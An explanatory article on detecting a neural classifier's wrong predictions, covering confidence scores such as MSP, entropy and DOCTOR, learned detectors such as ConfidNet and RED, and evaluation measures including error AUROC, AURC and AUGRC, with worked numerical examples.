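# Misclassification detection: flagging a classifier's errors by confidence, nearest neighbours and graphs

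## What an error flag does and how its quality is measured

Misclassification detection is the task of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones before the correct answers are known. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased. All classifiers make mistakes, and a wrong prediction has the same form as a correct one. A misclassification detector therefore gives each prediction a reliability score, which should be high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the detector puts an error flag on any prediction that scores below it. A person may then check the flagged prediction, a slower model may take over, or the system may give no answer.

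The idea dates back to at least 1957, when Chi-Keung Chow analysed character-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave the task its present form, which is to predict which unseen test examples a trained network misclassifies. Research on the problem now goes by several names, including failure prediction, failure detection and selective classification. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that these fields share the goal of preventing silent failures, which are errors that occur without warning.

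### What a trained classifier outputs

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable constants. Training adjusts the constants until the network's outputs agree with the labels on a large set of examples, and then the constants stay fixed. An image enters as a grid of pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list. The last list before the final step is the feature vector. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its feature vector holds 512 numbers, which act as an image's coordinates in a 512-dimensional space. Images of the same class tend to end up close together in this space, so some reliability scores measure distances there.

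The final layer computes one number per class, each a weighted sum of the entries in the feature vector. These class scores, or logits, can be any positive or negative number, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

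A classifier with three classes might give a photograph logits of 2.05 for cat, 1.32 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 7.77, 3.74 and 1.00, which add up to 12.51. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for fox. The classifier predicts "cat" because it has the largest probability. That probability, 0.62, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard reliability score.

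These numbers add up to one by construction, but nothing in the construction makes 0.62 the real chance that the animal is a cat. Exponentials also grow fast, so adding 1 to the cat logit raises the probability from 0.62 to 0.82. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, their network's wrong predictions had an average top probability of 80%. MSP can be a good signal of error even when it is a poor estimate of probability, because correct predictions in their experiments tended to score higher still.

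### From a score to a flag

The cat photograph gets a flag at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.50. Judging a score requires many predictions whose true answers are already known, but ten are enough to show how this works. The table lists them from most to least confident, with errors at places 4 and 9.

| Place | Confidence | Outcome | Error rate among predictions accepted so far | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
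|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | wrong | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | right | 0.200 | 0.2 |

Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. A threshold of 0.75 flags the predictions in places 8, 9 and 10, so coverage is 70%. One of the seven accepted predictions is wrong, which gives a selective risk of 14%, compared with 20% when nothing is flagged. The three predictions sent for review include one error and two correct predictions.

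The error at place 4 is harder to catch because any threshold high enough to flag it also flags five correct predictions ranked below it. In the usual account, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) formalizes, rejecting more examples reduces selective risk, but this holds only to the extent that errors are near the bottom of the ranking. Here a threshold of 0.92 rejects six predictions and accepts four, one of them wrong, so the selective risk is 25%, which is higher than the error rate with no rejections.

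### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its softmax outputs behave like probabilities, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. An error flag depends instead on whether wrong predictions score lower than right ones. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) splits uncertainty estimation into these two tasks, calibration and ranking.

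Jaeger and colleagues call calibration and the ability to separate errors from correct predictions entirely independent requirements, and two simple examples support this. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for flagging errors because wrong and correct predictions get the same score. Suppose another classifier gives 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one. It is very poorly calibrated, yet flagging every prediction below 0.985 catches all the errors and nothing else.

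The ten predictions also show this. Their average confidence is 0.82 and eight of them are right, so overall confidence is close to accuracy. Squaring every score turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.50 into 0.25, and lowers the average to 0.70, ten points below the accuracy. But the order of the predictions stays the same, so a threshold of 0.5625, which is 0.75 squared, flags the same three. Any strictly increasing function can improve or worsen calibration in this way without changing how the errors are ranked.

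Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that recalibrating a classifier with an increasing function does little to improve its error flags, though people often recalibrate for that purpose. Such recalibration rarely changes how predictions are ranked by confidence. The most common technique, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. With two classes, this is an increasing function of the top probability, so no two predictions can change places. With three or more, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes, so a few pairs may swap. To move many errors down the ranking, a method has to add information that reorders the predictions.

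Calibration is useful when people read a confidence score as a probability. A doctor who sees "80%" needs about 80% of such predictions to be correct. A system that only accepts or refers cases doesn't need calibrated scores, because its developers can use held-out labelled examples to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable error rate. Studies should report calibration and selective prediction performance separately, but they seldom do. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that studies of calibration tend to omit risk and coverage, while studies of selective prediction do not check whether the confidences are numerically accurate.

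### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

A second neighbouring task, out-of-distribution detection, means identifying inputs of a different kind from the training data. If someone gives the cat, dog and fox classifier a picture of a house number, every possible answer is wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the picture. Most errors, however, occur on more ordinary inputs. The classifier may label a plain photograph of a fluffy dog "cat" even though the training set held thousands like it. It may also correctly label a grainy night-time picture of a cat that is unlike anything in the training set.

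Misclassification detection looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the cases to find depend on the classifier. Out-of-distribution detection looks for outliers, which would be the same for any classifier. Jaeger and colleagues object that much work on outliers states the goal of detecting misclassifications but then tests outlier detection. In the standard outlier test, a method gets credit for accepting every familiar input, including those the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues add that what counts as an outlier is subjective when the change is gradual, as with blur or a new breed of dog.

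A change in training can make a classifier better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at ranking its own errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. One copy had ordinary training and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix copy was better at separating familiar pictures from handwritten digits, but it ranked its own errors less well. The paper proposes using two scores, each with its own threshold, so that an input must first pass as familiar and then its prediction must pass as trustworthy. This is a sensible design for a system that will face both unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications. For judging an error flag, the label that matters is whether the prediction was wrong.

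### Counting correctly ordered pairs

The most common measure of ranking is error AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

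Eight of the ten predictions are correct and two are wrong, which makes 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at place 4 has three correct predictions above it, and the error at place 9 has seven. So 10 of the 16 pairs are well ordered, and the error AUROC is 0.625. Real classifiers usually do much better. Gogulapati's network is right on 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and its MSP has an error AUROC of 0.923.

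When errors are rare, a figure like 0.923 can make a score look better than it is, because a small fraction of the many correct predictions can still outnumber the errors. Average precision, with errors as the positive class, makes this problem visible. Predictions are ranked from least to most confident. The precision at each error is the share of predictions up to and including that error that were wrong, and average precision is the mean of these values. In the ten-prediction case, the errors rank second and seventh, giving precisions of 1/2 and 2/7 and an average of 0.39. A random order would give about the error rate, 0.2.

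That dependence on the error rate makes average precision hard to compare between classifiers. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image experiments, MSP ranked errors better on CIFAR-10, with an error AUROC of 93%, than on CIFAR-100, with 87%. Yet its average precision for errors was lower on CIFAR-10, at 43% compared with 62%. The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 5% of its test images and the CIFAR-100 network on about 21%, and a flag is more likely to be correct when errors are common.

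### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate after flagging, which operators care about most and neither measure gives. It plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and the fourth column of the table is such a curve in ten steps. Geifman and colleagues draw it for a CIFAR-100 classifier with MSP as the score. The risk is about 0.29 when every prediction is accepted and falls to about 0.06 when only the more confident half is accepted.

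They summarise the curve by its area, AURC, which is the plain average of the selective risks over all coverages. For N predictions in falling order of confidence:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N, where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident.

The ten selective risks in the table add up to 1.307, so their average, the AURC, is 0.131. A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random.

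AURC alone is a poor measure of a flag's quality, because it depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. A weaker classifier might make five errors in ten predictions, all ranked at the bottom, in places 6 to 10. This ranking is the best possible, yet its AURC is 0.177, worse than the 0.131 of the mediocre ranking in the table. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of methods that identify molecules, gives the same warning about models with a high overall error rate.

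Geifman and colleagues address this by subtracting the best AURC possible given the classifier's errors. A perfect ranking, which is available only in hindsight, puts every error last. With two errors in ten predictions, its selective risk is zero up to place 8, 1/9 at place 9 and 2/10 at place 10, which averages to 0.031. The difference, called excess AURC, is 0.131 − 0.031 = 0.100 here and would be 0 for a perfect ranking. For large test sets with error rate r, the best AURC is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where ln is the natural logarithm. *When should we trust the annotation?* then divides the excess by the difference between the AURC of a random order and that of a perfect one. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, here 0.2, so the result is 0.100 / (0.2 − 0.031), or 59% of the distance from perfect to random.

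Some images are ambiguous even to experts, and no score computed from such an image could predict which answer its label records. Rabanser and Papernot list this irreducible noise as a separate source of the gap between a real score and the ideal one. Part of an excess AURC may therefore be impossible to remove.

Excess AURC also still depends partly on the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues tested a small convolutional network that classified 94.35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a large vision transformer that classified 98.76% correctly. Their error AUROCs were close, at 93.7% and 94.9%, but their AURCs, multiplied by 1,000 as is customary, were 5.62 and 0.95. Subtracting the best achievable values, given by the formula above, leaves an excess of about 4.0 for the first network and 0.9 for the second, a far wider gap than expected from the small difference in ranking.

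### Confident errors and AUGRC

The trouble lies in how AURC weighs individual errors. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows that AURC is the same thing as a weighted sum of errors, with weights that depend only on rank. An error at place t counts in every selective risk from R_t onwards, and its contribution is

(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N.

In the ten-prediction case, the error at place 4 contributes 0.110 and the one at place 9 contributes 0.021. An error at place 1 would contribute 0.293. With 10,000 predictions, an error at place 1 contributes about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

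*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) regards this as a defect and proposes another measure, AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk, shown in the last column of the table, is the number of accepted errors as a share of all predictions, accepted or not. The ten values in that column add up to 0.9, so AUGRC, their mean, is 0.09. This means that, on average over the thresholds, 9% of all predictions are both wrong and accepted. In AUGRC, the weight of an error falls in equal steps from the top place to the bottom one. With 10,000 predictions, an error in the top place weighs only twice as much as one in the middle.

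Moving the two errors among the ten predictions shows the difference. If they are at places 6 and 7 instead of 4 and 9, error AUROC is still 10/16 and AUGRC is still 0.09, but AURC improves from 0.131 to 0.112. If they are at places 4 and 10, the ranking is better than with 6 and 7, because 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. AUGRC improves to 0.08, but AURC worsens from 0.112 to 0.120, even though accuracy is the same.

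Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score that a network learns during training with one that averages over many runs with parts of the network switched off at random. The learned score came with higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the averaged score had the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446, caused the reversal. The researchers looked at those images and found that the labels were ambiguous or plainly incorrect. Across six datasets and 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

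AUGRC also has a formula that separates its two ingredients:

AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

The first term is the amount that imperfect ranking adds, and the second is what remains under a perfect ranking. Their sum is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or only one is wrong and it is the more confident. For Gogulapati's network with MSP, the formula gives about 0.0076, compared with 0.035 for random scores and 0.0025 for a perfect ranking. For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.08 and the average over ten steps gives 0.09. They differ because the formula treats a step function as a smooth curve, and the difference becomes negligible on large test sets.

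AUGRC seems a better choice than AURC for comparing scores. AURC gives more weight to confident errors, which seems prudent because no reasonable threshold will stop these errors, which makes them the worst kind. But most of the extra weight comes from tiny coverages, where the system would accept one or two predictions in a hundred, and few people would run a system that way. Once a system is in service, the selective risk at its actual threshold tells users what to expect better than any area measure does, and Traub and colleagues keep it for that purpose. Researchers have not settled the choice between AURC and AUGRC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still uses excess AURC as its main measure and reports AUGRC beside it.

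All of these measures treat every error as equally bad, even though a missed tumour and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURC and excess AURC while the errors of one do more harm, and the argument extends to any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers. The measures are also unstable on small samples. Moving the error at place 4 up to place 1 raises AURC from 0.131 to 0.314. Because the Pap smear study had only 917 images, it reports AURC for each split of the data as well as for the whole.

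### When a method changes the classifier

Error AUROC has a more serious flaw when a method changes the classifier as well as the score, because the changed classifier makes different errors for the flag to find. Suppose a new training procedure leaves all ten confidences the same but turns the correct predictions at places 8 and 10 into mistakes.

| Measure | Original classifier | Changed classifier |
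|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Error AUROC (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Average precision for errors (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The changed classifier is worse in practice, because it lets through more errors at low thresholds and no fewer at any other threshold. Error AUROC, average precision and excess AURC still improve, because the two new errors are easy to find. Only AURC and AUGRC, which take accuracy into account, get worse.

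This has misled people in practice. ConfidNet is a small extra network that learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its original paper reported a better error AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a method that averages the softmax outputs over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues obtained the same result in their own benchmark, FD-Shifts, but also found that the averaging method's training had made its classifier more accurate. On AURC, again times 1,000, the averaging method did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and better by a wider margin on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7).

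The methods below are post-hoc, meaning that they work with an already trained classifier and don't change its predictions. Training-time methods change the classifier itself. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) reports that one of them, OpenMix, uses 300,000 extra images and reaches 97.12% accuracy, compared with 97.55% for the ordinary network. Post-hoc scores for the same classifier are all evaluated on the same errors, so error AUROC compares them fairly. When accuracy is fixed, AUGRC depends only on error AUROC, so the two measures rank these scores in the same order. AURC can still rank them differently, and examining the most confident errors can help explain why.

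## Flags read from the classifier's own output

The reliability scores that need the least computation use only what a classifier already produces, its logits and softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline for this family by putting a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). They tested it on digits, photographs, film reviews, news articles and tweets, and each time it separated errors from correct predictions better than chance. Error AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits, 96% for part-of-speech tagging of newspaper text, and 82% for a linear model classifying film reviews as positive or negative. MSP takes no extra training and almost no extra computation, so a newer score has to beat it by enough to justify any it adds.

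### What each score measures

MSP does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities or the two largest logits, so it also depends on the second most likely class. The cat photograph has logits of 2.05, 1.32 and 0 and probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, so its margin is 0.32 in probabilities and 0.73 in logits. A small margin means that a slight change in the input could change the prediction to the second class.

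Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities. For K classes it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal probability. The photograph's entropy is 0.86, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. High entropy indicates uncertainty, so detectors use negative entropy as the reliability score.

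Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, also use the whole list, but they add up the squares:

g = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

The sum of the squared softmax probabilities, g, is the chance that two labels drawn independently from those probabilities would agree. For the photograph, g is 0.62² + 0.30² + 0.08² = 0.48. DOCTOR flags a prediction when (1 − g)/g, here 1.08, exceeds a threshold. This ratio falls as g rises, so g itself serves as the reliability score.

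DOCTOR is derived from the ideal rule of flagging every input whose true probability of error exceeds some level. That probability is unknown, but Granese and colleagues prove that it lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, with both limits loosened by a term that grows as the classifier's probabilities depart from the true ones. Without that term, the limits for the photograph are 0.31 and 0.52. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the chance of error would be 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and MSP would give the best possible ranking. DOCTOR can therefore improve on MSP only where the probabilities are wrong, and the proof does not guarantee that it will.

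Maximum logit and energy are computed directly from the logits, without the softmax. The maximum logit here is 2.05. The energy is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, −ln(12.51) = −2.53, and its negative, 2.53, is the reliability score. Both scores come from work on unfamiliar inputs, where the general level of the logits can be informative. The softmax cancels that level, so adding 3 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged but raise the maximum logit to 5.05 and the negative energy to 5.53. MSP depends only on the difference between the maximum logit and the negative energy, and here it is e^(2.05 − 2.53) = e^(−0.48) = 0.62.

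The general level seems mostly unhelpful for ranking errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared these scores on four convolutional networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained only a new final layer for each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, two other sets of ordinary photographs, and OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. They ran each pairing of network and dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs, each with 1,000 test images.

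| Score | Average error AUROC over 48 runs |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.874 |
| Negative entropy | 0.870 |
| Maximum logit | 0.804 |
| Negative energy | 0.784 |

Kalita and Singh attribute the weak result for energy to the new final layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so MSP, margin, entropy and DOCTOR's sum all depend on a single number and rank predictions identically. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ, because every score except MSP also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The table adds two more photographs to the first one.

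| Photograph | Cat, dog, fox | MSP | Margin | Entropy (lower is more confident) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

MSP ranks the photographs A, B, C from most to least reliable. The margin puts B first because B's second most likely class has a low probability. Entropy and the sum of squares put C first because the classifier gives fox almost no probability, even though it rates cat and dog as nearly equally likely. Putting C first seems backwards for catching errors, because C has the largest chance of error by the classifier's own probabilities.

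Disagreements like these occur mainly among low-confidence predictions. When MSP is 0.95, the other classes' probabilities total only 0.05, and how that total is divided changes the sum of squares by less than 0.0025. DOCTOR and MSP can rank two such predictions differently only if their MSPs differ by about 0.001 or less. An accurate classifier makes most of its predictions at high confidence, so the two scores have nearly the same error AUROC. Granese and colleagues report 94.0% for DOCTOR and 93.8% for MSP on CIFAR-10, 87.0% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100, and no difference on two other image sets.

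The DOCTOR paper reports larger gains on text, such as 89.7% against 87.4% on reviews of fashion products, but these are doubtful. One of its text datasets has film reviews in two classes, where DOCTOR and MSP must rank identically, yet the paper reports different AUROCs for them, 84.4% and 83.7%. A second variant of DOCTOR, which uses only MSP, shows the same apparent gains. The gains probably come from the set of thresholds used in the evaluation, not from a better ranking.

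Granese and colleagues got a more convincing gain by changing the input. They nudged every pixel slightly in a direction computed from DOCTOR's own score, then scored the altered image. Error AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.0% to 95.2%. To catch 95% of the errors, the detector had to reject 13.9% of the correct predictions, down from 17.9%. The method requires access to the network's internals, and the researchers chose the size of the nudge using results on the same datasets.

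### What temperature scaling can reorder

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, which developers choose to match confidence to accuracy on held-out labelled examples. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows how to compute the new probabilities from the old ones without the logits, by raising each old probability to the power 1/T and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

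At T = 2, which flattens the probabilities, the MSPs of photographs A, B and C become 0.49, 0.46 and 0.51. C moves from last place to first, which gives the same order as entropy and DOCTOR. At T = ½, which sharpens the probabilities, the MSPs become 0.80, 0.82 and 0.67, which gives the same order as the margin. In this example, changing the temperature only produces rankings that other output scores already give. Two inputs with the same list of probabilities get the same MSP at any temperature.

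*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives an extreme example of the two-class case, where temperature scaling cannot reorder the confidences. A language model answered medical questions with confidences between 0.5 and 1. The best temperature, about 48, squeezed them into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 but left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

The evidence on temperature scaling with more classes is mixed. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that it improved the ranking of errors in most of the 523 ImageNet classifiers studied. Rabanser and Papernot found little benefit in three networks tested on CIFAR-100. In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs, the average error AUROC stayed at 0.876. Other recalibration methods can harm the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning, which gives all predictions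 in a wide band of confidence the same new value, erasing their ranking.

The conflict probably comes from the choice of classifiers. MSP ranks some networks' errors unusually badly, and *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) shows that the score can be at fault. The paper tested more than 20 adjustable scores computed from the logits on 84 ImageNet classifiers. After tuning, even the classifiers whose errors had been ranked worst did about as well as others of similar accuracy, and those that improved most tended to be underconfident. For such classifiers, it is worth tuning the temperature or another logit score before trying anything more elaborate.

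### Detectors that learn from labelled errors

The scores so far follow fixed formulas, with at most a few constants to tune. One can instead train a second model to recognise the classifier's mistakes. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, argue that MSP is a poor target for such a model, because the largest probability tends to be high even when the prediction is wrong. Their target is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If the first photograph shows a cat, this is 0.62, the same as MSP, but if it shows a dog, it is 0.30.

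The probability a classifier assigns to the true class separates its correct predictions from its errors almost perfectly. If it is above 1/2, the prediction must be correct, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes (so 1/3 here), the prediction must be wrong, because some class always has at least 1/K. Between these values, the prediction can be correct or wrong. Computing this probability requires the true label, so Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet to estimate it.

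ConfidNet is a stack of five layers that takes the classifier's feature vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the true-class probability on labelled examples, while the classifier stays frozen. In a second stage, the researchers adjust a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, which gives ConfidNet its own features without changing the classifier's predictions. ConfidNet's error AUROC was 92.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.5% for MSP, and 86.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.7%. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is close to average precision, improved more over MSP, from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network on handwritten digits.

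An accurate classifier makes few mistakes to learn from, especially on its training data. The true-class probability helps because it also varies among correct predictions. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet to predict only whether the classifier was right, the area for CIFAR-10 errors fell from 49.9% to 48.0%. They also tried training it on a held-out tenth of the examples, where the errors are more like those the classifier makes in use. With so few examples, the digit result dropped from 57.3% to 33.4%, below MSP's. The held-out set helped only on CIFAR-100, and only slightly, where it contained many errors because the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones.

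In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) handle scarce errors by correcting MSP instead of replacing it. Their detector, RED, gives each labelled example a target of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, then subtracts MSP from the target to get a gap. For the cat photograph, the gap is 0.38 if the answer is right and −0.62 if it is wrong. RED fits a Gaussian process to these gaps. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates a value for a new input from known values at similar inputs, with a margin of uncertainty. RED measures similarity in both the raw input and the softmax outputs, and adds the estimated gap to MSP to get its score.

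Far from any labelled example, the estimated gap shrinks towards zero, so RED falls back on plain MSP, which makes it a safe addition. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive of test problems, mostly small tables of measurements. RED had the best average rank of eight methods. In average precision for errors, it was significantly better than MSP on 87 datasets and worse on none, with no clear difference on 35. In error AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. Its lead over MSP was largest on datasets where the classifier made few errors.

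ConfidNet did poorly in the same tests, with an average rank of about 6 compared with 2.8 for MSP, and it did worst on the larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, average precision for errors was 49.9% for RED, 47.1% for MSP and 45.8% for ConfidNet. This seems to contradict Corbière and colleagues, but Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every detector the logits as input instead of the feature vector that ConfidNet was designed to use. RED cannot learn from a classifier that makes no mistakes on the available examples. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore suggest setting aside labelled data that include at least one error, although a single error is hardly enough to trust the result.

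A threshold can also depend too heavily on a single labelled error. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, average the softmax outputs of all correct predictions for each class and measure how far a new output lies from that average. They set the threshold for a class at the distance of the nearest wrong prediction. One mislabelled training image with a very confident prediction would pull this threshold almost to zero, and the system would then refuse nearly everything in that class. The distance itself adds little to MSP and DOCTOR's sum, g. In their digit classifier the class averages lie close to total certainty, and the squared distance from total certainty is 1 − 2 × MSP + g.

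### Why confident errors get through

A classifier may assign the same probabilities to a typical cat and an unusual dog, such as 0.99 for "cat" and small remainders for "dog" and "fox". Any score computed from those probabilities alone is the same for both, so no threshold can flag the dog without also flagging the cat. Their feature vectors may still be far apart.

Shin and Kim quantify this loss for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 numbers in its feature vector, to motivate CANARY, a detector that adds a feature distance to MSP. For a given image, MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and small steps along the 767 independent directions at right angles to it have almost no effect.

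The figure is less damning than it sounds, because any single number that varies smoothly with 768 inputs has the same property, including a perfect reliability score. Shin and Kim note that the argument is local, since the sensitive direction differs from image to image. The argument shows where additional information would have to be, but experiments are needed to establish whether there is any.

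When a network has few classes, its probabilities completely omit some of the information in its features. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 has 512 features and ten logits, and its probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those logits. The features can therefore move any distance in at least 503 of 512 independent directions without changing any probability. The lost information may not help detect errors, though, because training should concentrate whatever separates the classes in the directions that the final layer uses.

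According to Rabanser and Papernot, if a separately trained model predicts a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence ranking has room to improve. ConfidNet, which takes the whole feature vector as input, predicts mistakes better than the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only by 0.6 points of error AUROC on each.

### Whether stable predictions are more reliable

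Running the classifier again on slightly altered copies of the image might recover useful information that a single output omits. A prediction seems more dependable if it stays the same under small changes, such as a two-degree rotation. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild alterations: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two parts: the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged, and one minus the average change in MSP. If five of six altered copies of the cat photograph are still labelled "cat" and MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2 = 0.89.

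In the 48 runs, the consistency score had an average error AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP, and was lower for all 16 pairings of network and dataset. The share of unchanged labels alone reached only 0.700. Computing the score took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction. The AUROC results were similar for vision transformers and for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, although the gap shrank to 0.016 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

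Stability was least useful for detecting confident errors. About 600 images per run had an MSP of at least 0.90, and 15 of those predictions were errors. On these images, the share of unchanged labels separated right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 0.508, while the logit margin scored 0.773.

An inequality explains most of this. An alteration can change the label only if it moves the logits by at least the logit margin divided by √2. For the cat photograph, with a margin of 0.73, that minimum is 0.52. Whether a label changes thus depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found that the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. Mild alterations move the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by about the same amount.

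Errors on the retinal scans can be both confident and stable. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, while the test set was split equally among four classes. One frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as any others. Adjusting the logits for the known difference in class frequencies helped far more than any check for stability could, raising the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% across all the networks tested on these scans.

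Averaging the predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image, then taking the confidence of the average, did beat MSP on ordinary images. It scored 0.939 against 0.920 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, but made no difference in a more varied set of 13 models. Averaging can improve the probability estimates, whereas counting disagreements mostly measures the margin again, with added noise.

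The consistency score did help when something had corrupted the output itself. It beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, where the classifiers were badly overconfident, but did worse than the margin on blurred images. Blurring the noisy images was the most informative alteration, because it removes some of the noise and so exposes predictions that the noise had caused. Combining the consistency measures with confidence gave large gains on noisy images only when the training data for the combination included labelled examples of similar noise. Without them, the gain was less than 0.01, so this check is unlikely to help much with unforeseen kinds of damage.

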